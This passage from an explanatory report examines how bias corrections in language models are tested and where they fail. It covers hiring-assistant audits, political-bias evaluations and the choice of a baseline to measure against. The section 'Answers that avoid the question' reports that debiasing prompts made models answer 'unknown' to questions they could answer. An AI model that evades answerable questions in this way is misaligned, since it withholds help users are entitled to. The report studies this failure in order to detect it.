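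Paraschou and colleagues found that training to reduce bias raised overall accuracy but made models worse on some questions. They trained three models with direct preference optimization on gender questions from BBQ, then tested nine kinds of bias. Total accuracy rose for every kind in every model. But on questions that lacked the information needed to answer, accuracy on physical appearance fell significantly in all three models. In Llama 3.1 8B, it also fell on sexual orientation and disability. The models had started to pick a person when the right answer was "unknown", though accuracy doesn't measure whether they picked the stereotyped one. Part of Mistral 7B's overall improvement came from replying in the required format more often, which is unrelated to bias.

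Side effects can also be helpful. In *BiasFreeBench*, preference training on gender examples alone reduced other biases about as well as training on all the available types. The two experiments used different training examples, so there is no general rule for predicting whether side effects will help or harm, and the employer has to measure them.

Separate checks on gender and university can both pass while a combination of them fails:

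| Positive comments | University A | University B |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 70% | 30% |
| Women | 30% | 70% |

With equal numbers in each cell, men and women both get 50 percent positive comments, and so do A and B, but women from A and men from B are still at a large disadvantage. Detecting this requires enough comments for each of the four cells, so the list of combinations should be short and fixed in advance.

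In real models, bias on one combination of attributes is a poor guide to bias on another. Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models*, tested six models on BBQ questions that combine race with gender or with social class. When the text contained the answer, the models were more accurate on race and class questions if the answer fitted a stereotype, but five of the six were more accurate on race and gender questions if it contradicted one.

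### Equal numbers, different portrayals

Counting the characters in a model's texts shows who appears but not how the texts portray them. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten models for the opening of a story about a person in each of 106 occupations, 75 times per occupation, and inferred the main character's gender from the name. Women made up at least 80 percent of the characters in 35 occupations, and men did so in only five. The average share of men was 14 to 29 percentage points below their share of the American workforce, depending on the model.

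The order of the occupations remained stereotyped. The researchers ranked the occupations by the share of men in each model's outputs and compared this ranking with people's ratings of how masculine each job seems. On a measure where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones, agreement with the ratings was 0.46 to 0.74, while agreement with the workforce statistics was 0.34 to 0.66. All ten models were closer to the ratings, though for GPT-4o the difference was small (0.57 against 0.54). These models are from 2024 and early 2025, but the problem can arise in any model, because a correction that multiplies the odds of a woman by the same factor in every job raises the number of women without changing the ranking.

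Chen, Zhan and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback caused the excess of women, because GPT-2 XL, a much older model without such training, wrote about men 82 percent of the time. But GPT-2 XL also differs in size and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of that training.

They didn't measure how the stories described the characters. They do cite an analysis by Wan and colleagues, who found in 2023 that ChatGPT's recommendation letters more often praised women for kindness and men for expertise. A correction to the number of women would leave that difference in place. Suppose a model writes 800 stories about surgeons after such a correction, with these invented results:

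| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Number of stories | 400 | 400 |
| Positive in sentiment | 80% | 80% |
| Praise mainly for warmth | 60% | 25% |
| Praise mainly for skill | 20% | 55% |
| Chance that two stories share a plot type | 52% | 25% |

The share of women is 50 percent, with a margin of 3.5 points, so the correction has reached its target. The outputs also pass a sentiment test, because praise for warmth and praise for other traits are both positive. But comparing the traits described for women with those described for men shows a 35-point gap in praise for warmth, with a margin of about 6 points.

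The last row tests for flattening, which means portraying the members of a group as more alike than they are. If $s_k$ is the share of a group's stories with plot type $k$, the chance that two randomly chosen stories have the same plot type is $\sum_k s_k^2$. Here 70 percent of the stories about women concern the conflict between work and family, and three other plots get 10 percent each. The men's stories are spread evenly over four plots. Equalising the traits might not fix this, because a model could praise every woman for skill and still give them all the same plot. Corrections that use personas especially need this check, since simulated members of a group often vary less than real ones.

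An auditor can't list every trait in advance, so a broader test is to remove names, pronouns and other explicit references to gender from the stories and ask readers, or a classifier trained on other stories, to guess the character's gender. If they guess correctly clearly more than half the time, the portrayals still differ. One remedy is to have the model write each story about a character of unspecified gender, then draw the gender at random and fill in the name and pronouns. This makes the traits and plots independent of gender, but it rules out stories in which gender matters to the plot.

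### Answers that avoid the question

Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models*, measured how often debiasing prompts make a model decline to answer, on both the unanswerable and the answerable questions in BBQ. In one method they added a short phrase meant to make the model use what it knows about bias, and in another they asked it to reason step by step about avoiding bias. The bias scores below run from −100 to 100, with 0 as the ideal, and the other figures are percentages of answers:

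| | Bias score, unanswerable | Correct, unanswerable | Bias score, answerable | Correct, answerable | "Unknown", answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 3.00 | 35.9 | 4.69 | 77.3 | 13.4 |
| With added phrase | 0.15 | 90.0 | 3.10 | 17.1 | 77.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.46 | 78.6 | 1.87 | 89.1 | 7.1 |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 0.03 | 98.0 | 1.49 | 71.5 | 26.8 |

Every bias score improved, but Mistral 7B now got fewer than one in five answerable questions right. The bias score for answerable questions leaves out "unknown" answers, so it can't detect this kind of failure.

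Yang and colleagues then removed the "unknown" option. On the unanswerable questions, the added phrase changed Mistral's split between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped answers from 57 and 42 percent to 47 and 46. But wrong answers on the answerable questions rose from 12 to 30 percent, so some of the new balance probably came from guessing.

*Evaluating and Mitigating Social Bias for Large Language Models in Open-ended Settings* (2024) reports the same pattern on a larger scale. Over 350,952 records, a self-debiasing prompt worsened the overall bias score on answerable questions and sharply reduced accuracy for most demographic categories.

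These results affect how we should interpret the main finding of *BiasFreeBench*, that prompting works better than training. The benchmark's score is the share of answers that are either "unknown" or contrary to the stereotype. On BBQ, Qwen2.5 7B scored 44 without correction, 48 on average with the training methods and 68 with the prompting methods. Prompting also had the higher average on the other five models that received both. But the test includes only unanswerable BBQ questions, where "unknown" is always right. Step-by-step prompting raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 47 to 92 while its "unknown" answers rose from 20 to 88 percent, and the benchmark can't show whether the model would also decline to answer when it had enough information. The comparison also puts training at a disadvantage, because all four training methods used other datasets, whereas the prompts were applied directly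 to the test questions.

The score can't detect overcorrection either, since a model that always contradicted the stereotype would get 100. When GPT-4o-mini had to recheck its answers, it gave counter-stereotyped answers 36 percent of the time and stereotyped ones 21 percent, whereas an even-handed model would give both at about the same rate.

Training can harm abilities unrelated to bias. One method in *BiasFreeBench* trains a copy of the model to be biased and subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original. It raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 52 to 83 but lowered its accuracy by 23 points on a reading test and by 34 on a test of cause and effect. The other training methods barely affected these abilities in most cases.

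Gallegos and colleagues excluded questions when the model didn't answer with one of the listed options. On gender questions, the share excluded rose from 0.3 percent to 5.1 percent after the follow-up message. That increase is too small to explain their result, but a larger one could make a correction look successful by removing difficult cases.

The employer's assistant could avoid the question without refusing by writing "relevant experience" about everyone. To test for this, the employer can use pairs of résumés in which recruiters agree that one candidate is clearly stronger, and check whether the corrected comments still favour that candidate as often as before.

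### After the model or prompt changes

A correction that works on one model may do little on its replacement. Sivakumar and colleagues prefaced the question with statements that reverse occupational stereotypes, such as that all flutists are men and all drummers are women. They correlated each model's bias across occupations with its bias when it simply continued the sentence. With the statements added, the correlation fell from 0.98 to −0.62 for Llama 3 8B, so the pattern partly reversed, but only from 0.97 to 0.87 for Falcon 40B. A correlation doesn't measure the size of a bias, so the employer should track the gap itself.

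The employer should rerun all the tests before any change to the model, the prompt or the classifier goes live. Testing on a fixed set of résumés shows whether the assistant has changed, and testing on a fresh sample shows whether the correction still suits current candidates. The employer should also hold back some test résumés until the final check, because repeated adjustments gradually fit the correction to the résumés used to guide them.

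Between updates, the employer can check a sample every week. A 5 percent significance threshold would give two or three false alarms a year. A threshold of three standard errors reduces that to about one every seven years, but with 385 comments per university, only a shift of about 11 points or more would trigger an alarm. Combining four weeks of comments lowers that minimum to about 5 points.

### When to withdraw a correction

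Limits for each test should be in writing before anyone sees the results, since almost any side effect can seem acceptable afterwards.

| Sign of failure | Response |
|---|---|
| The gap returns on new résumés or wordings | Refit on more varied examples and test on unused ones |
| The gap reverses | Weaken the correction |
| The interval is wider than the acceptable gap | Collect more résumés before deciding |
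| Another group or combination does worse | Add it to the target, or use a narrower correction |
| Counts match but traits or plots differ | Correct the portrayal, or assign the group after writing |
| Refusals rise, or comments no longer separate strong from weak candidates | Remove the instruction that causes it and try hiding the group instead |
| Results change after an update | Restore the previous version while refitting |

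The employer should withdraw the correction if a repeat test on fresh résumés confirms that the correction harms another group more than it helps the intended one, or that the comments have become too inaccurate to use. The employer should also withdraw it if an update has made the earlier tests irrelevant and nobody can repeat them.

Withdrawing the correction brings back the original bias. If that bias was serious enough to correct, the employer should stop showing the comments to hiring managers until a replacement passes, and have people reassess the candidates the faulty version may have affected.

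## When the baseline carries one group's preferences

The employer can measure the gap correctly, close it and pass every check, and still have an assistant that judges candidates as one group would. That group's preferences can become the standard when particular people answer the survey or comment on the résumés, when someone merges their answers into a single distribution, or when someone decides that the model should match it.

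### Who answered, and who chose them

The choice of judges matters even for subjects that don't seem political. In the book ratings that Meister and colleagues collected, Republicans were more interested than Democrats in *Washington's Crossing*, which is about the American Revolutionary War, while Democrats preferred *A Short History of Women*. A bookseller that hired mostly Democrats to rate its recommendations would build their taste into the target, even if it asked them nothing about politics.

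Judges can also misread people unlike themselves. When Meister and colleagues paid people to guess how various groups would answer, they left out the questions about other countries because annotations from Western populations don't accurately reflect views elsewhere. A developer whose raters all live in one country has the same problem with users abroad, but can't solve it by dropping the questions.

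Whoever commissions the system usually picks the judges. If an employer asks its own senior recruiters to supply the baseline, it gets the views of people whose earlier choices the company approved of, and the candidates have no say. Whoever commissions the system has even more direct influence when a model simulates the judges. In Guan and colleagues' experiment, the simulated recruiter's preference for top-ranked universities came from the prompt.

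### What averaging does to a small group

Even a perfectly representative sample can produce a target that suits one group much better than another. Suppose one group makes up 80 percent of a population and says yes to a question 70 percent of the time, while a second group makes up the other 20 percent and says yes 20 percent of the time. The target is the pooled share of yes answers, 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 60 percent. With two possible answers, total variation distance is the absolute difference between the shares of yes, so the target is 0.10 from the large group and 0.40 from the small one.

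For two groups with population shares $w_1$ and $w_2$, yes rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and pooled rate $q$,

$$|p_1 - q| = w_2\,|p_1 - p_2|, \qquad |p_2 - q| = w_1\,|p_1 - p_2|$$

Each group's distance from the target is proportional to the size of the other group, so on every question, a group a quarter the size of the other is four times as far from the target. A model that matches the target exactly has a measured gap of zero, which doesn't reflect this difference.

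Other targets distribute the distance differently:

| Target share of yes | Distance from large group | Distance from small group | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent (always the most common answer) | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 70 percent | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 60 percent (pooled) | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 45 percent | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Setting the target at the large group's rate minimises the average distance per person, but it ignores the small group completely. A developer who minimised that average would choose this target without intending to exclude anyone. The 45 percent target is equally far from both groups, but it gives each member of the small group four times as much influence as each member of the large group, and it makes "no" the more common answer when most people say "yes". Choosing between these targets means deciding how much each person and each group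 should count, which the survey can't determine.

An unbalanced panel makes the problem worse. If only 5 percent of the raters come from the small group, the pooled target rises to 67.5 percent. Weighting can correct this, but in a panel of 100 it would give more weight to just five people's ratings to represent the whole group.

### Employers' past decisions

Past hiring decisions are the easiest human baseline for an employer to get, because the files already exist. St George's Hospital Medical School in London used a similar baseline long before language models. A member of staff wrote a program to screen applicants by imitating the school's human selectors. Its decisions agreed with theirs in 90 to 95 percent of cases, which is a close match by the measures in this report. In 1988 Britain's Commission for Racial Equality found that the program marked down women and people with non-European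 names, and that the school had practised racial and sexual discrimination.

Discrimination law doesn't excuse an employer for copying its own past decisions. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids treating applicants differently because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It also forbids a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately screens out one group, unless the employer can show that it is job-related and necessary for the business. Agreement with earlier recruiters doesn't show this, because their preferences aren't evidence of who did the job well. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give cases about disproportionate effects low priority, but the order did not change the statute, and applicants can still bring such cases themselves. British law has a similar rule on indirect discrimination.

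In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, the callback rate for Black names was 0.67 times the rate for White names. A model that reproduced both rates exactly would match this baseline but fall well below the four-fifths threshold.

Which university someone attended is not a protected characteristic, so preferring A's graduates is not unlawful in itself. It could become unlawful if B's graduates are disproportionately Black or female and the preference has no connection with the work. Correcting the preference can also be unlawful, because the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from adjusting scores on employment-related tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A separate correction for each university is therefore easier to defend than one for each sex. A court might have to decide whether a model's score counts as such a test, but hiding the characteristic avoids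 that question.

### How two companies test for political bias

Matching the public's political opinions conflicts with staying even-handed. Suppose 60 percent of a country supports a new tax. A model that matched the public would express support for the tax in 60 percent of its replies when asked for a view. An even-handed model would avoid giving a view, and would write equally good essays for and against the tax on request.

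The test in OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics, each worded in five ways from emotionally liberal to emotionally conservative. A grader model, GPT-5 Thinking, looked for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing without good reason

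On a scale where 0 is ideal and 1 is very biased, two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, had worst scores of 0.138 and 0.107. The GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower. Answers to neutral prompts showed little or no bias, and heated liberal prompts biased the answers more than heated conservative ones did.

OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that about 5.75 percent of US conversations with Anthropic's own chatbot are political. If ChatGPT's share is similar, up to one in 575 of its political responses could show signs of bias. That rate is still low, but it depends on what the grader counts as bias.

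Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts in each pair ask for the same kind of text from opposing political sides, such as arguments for Democratic and for Republican healthcare policies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two replies were equally helpful, detailed and well supported. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97 percent of pairs, Grok 4 in 96, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself in 94, GPT-5 in 89 and Llama 4 Maverick in 66.

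A model can score high by being equally one-sided in both directions, so a high score doesn't mean that each text is balanced. Even Opus 4.1, which acknowledged opposing views most often, did so in only 46 percent of its replies. One-sidedness is reasonable when the user asked for a persuasive essay, but a high score is weaker evidence about what the model writes when the user takes no side.

Both companies used their own models as graders. Anthropic checked its results with GPT-5, which agreed with Sonnet 4.5 on 92 percent of the pairs, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85 percent of the time. The agreement shows that the graders are consistent, but two models could share a bias. They could also apply the same rubric differently. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful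 but didn't do what the user had asked.

Scores have risen since. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports 95 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96 percent for Sonnet 4.6. The 5.5 models reached 99 percent in October, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from the machine-run site The Stochastic Parrot. The site could not find how many prompt pairs the new figure was based on or what graded them. In its own test, which was designed differently, two of the models were even-handed on 34 to 36 of 36 pairs, but 36 pairs are too few to distinguish 95 percent from 99. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) refers to the 2025 test but gives no new scores.

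Anthropic judges a model's reply to one political side against its reply to the other. OpenAI also expects objectivity to stay the same whatever the slant of the prompt, but its graders use a rubric and sample answers based on the Model Spec, its own description of how its models should behave. Each company chose its own standard, and neither took it from public opinion. Both tests mainly reflect American politics. Anthropic counts every topic equally and concedes that an ideal test might weight the topics the public cares about most more heavily. The companies also had a commercial interest in looking neutral, since Anthropic published its test while the Trump administration was stepping up a campaign against "woke AI", as Fortune (2025) reported.

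### The same models under other baselines

Outside tests are less reassuring. In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, written for the Washington Post, Schaul (2026) put more than two dozen political questions to several models and recorded which side's arguments appeared in the answers. The model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments on nearly every question. Gemini gave both sides in over 90 percent of its answers, and even Grok used left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones on average. The implied baseline is that every answer should include both sides, which is stricter than requiring a model to help users on both sides equally.

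Four months later, Grok appeared to lean the other way. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report on a study in which Convovo, a research and design studio, told two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 midterm races. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92 percent of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97 percent. GPT still picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok still picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

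The instruction ruled out the balanced reply that both companies' rules for ordinary use would favour, and OpenAI objects that the test used a developer interface, not ChatGPT. Anthropic found in October that only about 0.01 percent of US Claude conversations included a request for voting advice. But Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that people were much more likely to ask for help deciding in judicial races and ballot measures, where they may have few other sources. A consistent lean could matter most in those contests.

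In Sweden, researchers used the positions of the parliamentary parties as the baseline. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes about 148,000 texts that six models wrote on 107 issues. The models favoured no single party and usually came out near the middle of Swedish politics, except for Grok, which deviated on migration, crime and gender. The middle depends on which parties are in parliament, so an election could move it away from a model whose outputs haven't changed.

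Users' perceptions are another possible baseline. In work described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Andrew Hall and two co-authors found that users overwhelmingly saw popular models as leaning left, and that a small change to the prompt made many models' answers seem more neutral. But this baseline again depends on whom the researchers ask, and an accurate answer can look slanted to someone who dislikes the facts.

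### The executive order on neutrality

President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), allows federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user's prompt calls for them or the user can readily see them. A vendor can meet this transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as its system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives) or its test results, so the order restricts hidden judgments more clearly than judgments in general.

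The order names one ideology, "diversity, equity, and inclusion", and counts the manipulation of racial or sexual representation in outputs as part of it. Its main example is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in images. Historical accuracy is a usable baseline for the Founding Fathers, but not for an invented chief executive, who has no true race or sex to match. A developer might be accused of manipulation for adjusting such characters to match the population, but might not be for leaving a lopsided default alone. A commentary from Brookings, a Washington research institute, raises the question of what freedom from "ideological dogmas such as DEI" would mean in practice.

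The Office of Management and Budget issued the guidance in December as *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). It restates the neutrality principle but leaves out the words "such as DEI". Agencies must obtain a usage policy, a summary of the model or its data, user guides and a way for users to report violations. They may also ask for bias tests, and the guidance gives pairs of political prompts as an example. It doesn't specify test questions, a passing score or a reference population. The president and the budget office chose the principle, but in practice each vendor can choose the baseline and grade itself. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

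Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, calls the guidance a good starting point but objects to this self-evaluation. Agencies have to change existing contracts only where practicable, although most major developers already had contracts. Hickok also argues that the government kept expanding its use of Grok even though a coalition that included Hickok's organisation had reported examples of conspiratorial output. If so, the written standard has had less effect than the decision about when to enforce it.

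### What to do when people disagree

Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways for a model to reflect disagreement in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024). An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers in one reply. A steerable model takes on a particular perspective when asked. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a given population does. In their early experiments, models generally matched people's survey answers less closely after alignment training than before it.

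The case for matching the population is that a system used by millions shouldn't make a minority's view look like everyone's, or erase a view that many people hold. Matching is the right aim for simulating a survey, but it is an odd way to advise people, because each user sees only one answer drawn from the distribution. In the example with the two groups, six users in ten would hear yes and four would hear no, regardless of their situation.

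Someone who wants groups treated equally can object that a group's size shouldn't determine how well a model serves it. This objection is strong for the employer's candidates, whose applications should be read the same way however many applicants share their background. For opinions, equal treatment requires choosing which sides to include, and a list of the two American parties would fit Sweden poorly.

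Showing the range of views lets every reader see the minority's position and the reasons for it, which a percentage can't convey. Someone must still decide which views are reasonable, and giving a fringe claim about vaccines equal space would mislead people. The approach also fails when the output must be a single decision, such as whether to interview a candidate.

Letting users or communities choose a perspective respects their independence, and both the executive order and Anthropic's rules for business customers allow it. But the person who chooses may not be the person affected. An employer, for example, could choose a perspective that harms its applicants. A community also has its own minorities, so a target based on its average repeats the 80/20 problem on a smaller scale.

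An auditor can also set no distributional target and judge each answer by its accuracy and reasoning. This is clearly right for factual questions, where an answer's popularity is irrelevant. For invented characters, Zheng and colleagues likewise argue that an auditor who can't defend a rule for dividing up representation should not construct a target. But the model will still produce some distribution, and an auditor who sets no target accepts whatever one its training created.

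Of these options, showing the range of views has the strongest case when a voter asks an open question, because it works within the one reply the voter reads. Equal treatment has to come first for the employer, because the recruiters disagree about people who have no part in that disagreement.

### Asking the public for rules

A developer can ask people how the model should behave instead of copying their answers. For Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), about 1,000 Americans, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region, voted on proposed rules for a chatbot or added their own on the online platform Polis. According to Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023), the process produced 75 principles, while the company's own set had 58. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic seeks public help to govern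 AI models* (2023) reports that the two sets overlapped by about half and that the public version was less biased across nine social categories.

Votes on rules also have to be combined. Polis can rank statements by group-aware consensus, which groups people who vote similarly and, roughly, multiplies the groups' rates of agreement. In the 80/20 example, a rule that 70 percent of the larger group and 20 percent of the smaller group support scores 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.14, while a rule that 60 percent of each group supports scores 0.36. Both rules have 60 percent support overall. This method protects small groups from rules they reject, but it also tends to leave out the questions on which groups differ most, so the developer has to settle those some other way.

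A sample from one country can't represent users elsewhere. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk to chatbots and rate the replies, and linked the ratings to each person's profile, so other researchers can calculate separate targets for different groups instead of one average. Larger surveys are not necessarily more useful for this purpose. Anthropic (2026) asked nearly 52,000 Americans about their hopes and fears for AI, but a fear of losing one's job doesn't show how a model should answer a question about abortion. Anthropic also surveyed 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries, but people who already use a product aren't a representative sample of the public.

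### Would safeguards help?

Reporting distances separately for each group exposes the averaging problem. Distances of 0.10 and 0.40 would show mismatches that a pooled distance of zero would hide. Each group needs enough respondents, since with only 20, the small group's 20 percent would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Separate reporting also can't reveal a group that nobody recorded.

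Publishing results against several baselines shows whether a conclusion depends on which one is used, as pass marks in AP-Bench often did. But the deployed model has only one output distribution for a given prompt, so it can't match baselines that differ, and a vendor can advertise whichever comparison looks best. Before testing, the developer should name the baseline the model is meant to match, then report the results for the others beside it.

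Public documentation works when outsiders can use it. Anthropic released its prompts and grading instructions, so anyone can rerun the test with different topics or another grader. A general description of a model's training would satisfy much of the federal guidance, but it wouldn't let outsiders run such a test. Documentation also doesn't give the people affected any power to change the target, and Hickok points out that complaints under the guidance usually go to the vendor, not to the government or the public.

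Consent is the hardest safeguard to apply. The employer can ask its recruiters whether their comments may serve as a baseline, but pollsters probably never asked respondents whether a company could train a model to imitate people like them. No individual can consent for all women or all Muslims, and someone who refuses will still encounter a model that imitates their group.

Refusals can also distort the baseline. If 200 people from the small group answer the question, 40 of them yes and 160 no, and half of those who said no withhold their consent, the group's recorded share of yes rises from 20 to 33 percent. The people who refused have moved the target away from their own answer. A better use of consent is to let members of a group see how a baseline describes them and challenge it before anyone adopts it as a target. The employer, for example, would show the proposed standard to graduates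 of both universities as well as to the recruiters.
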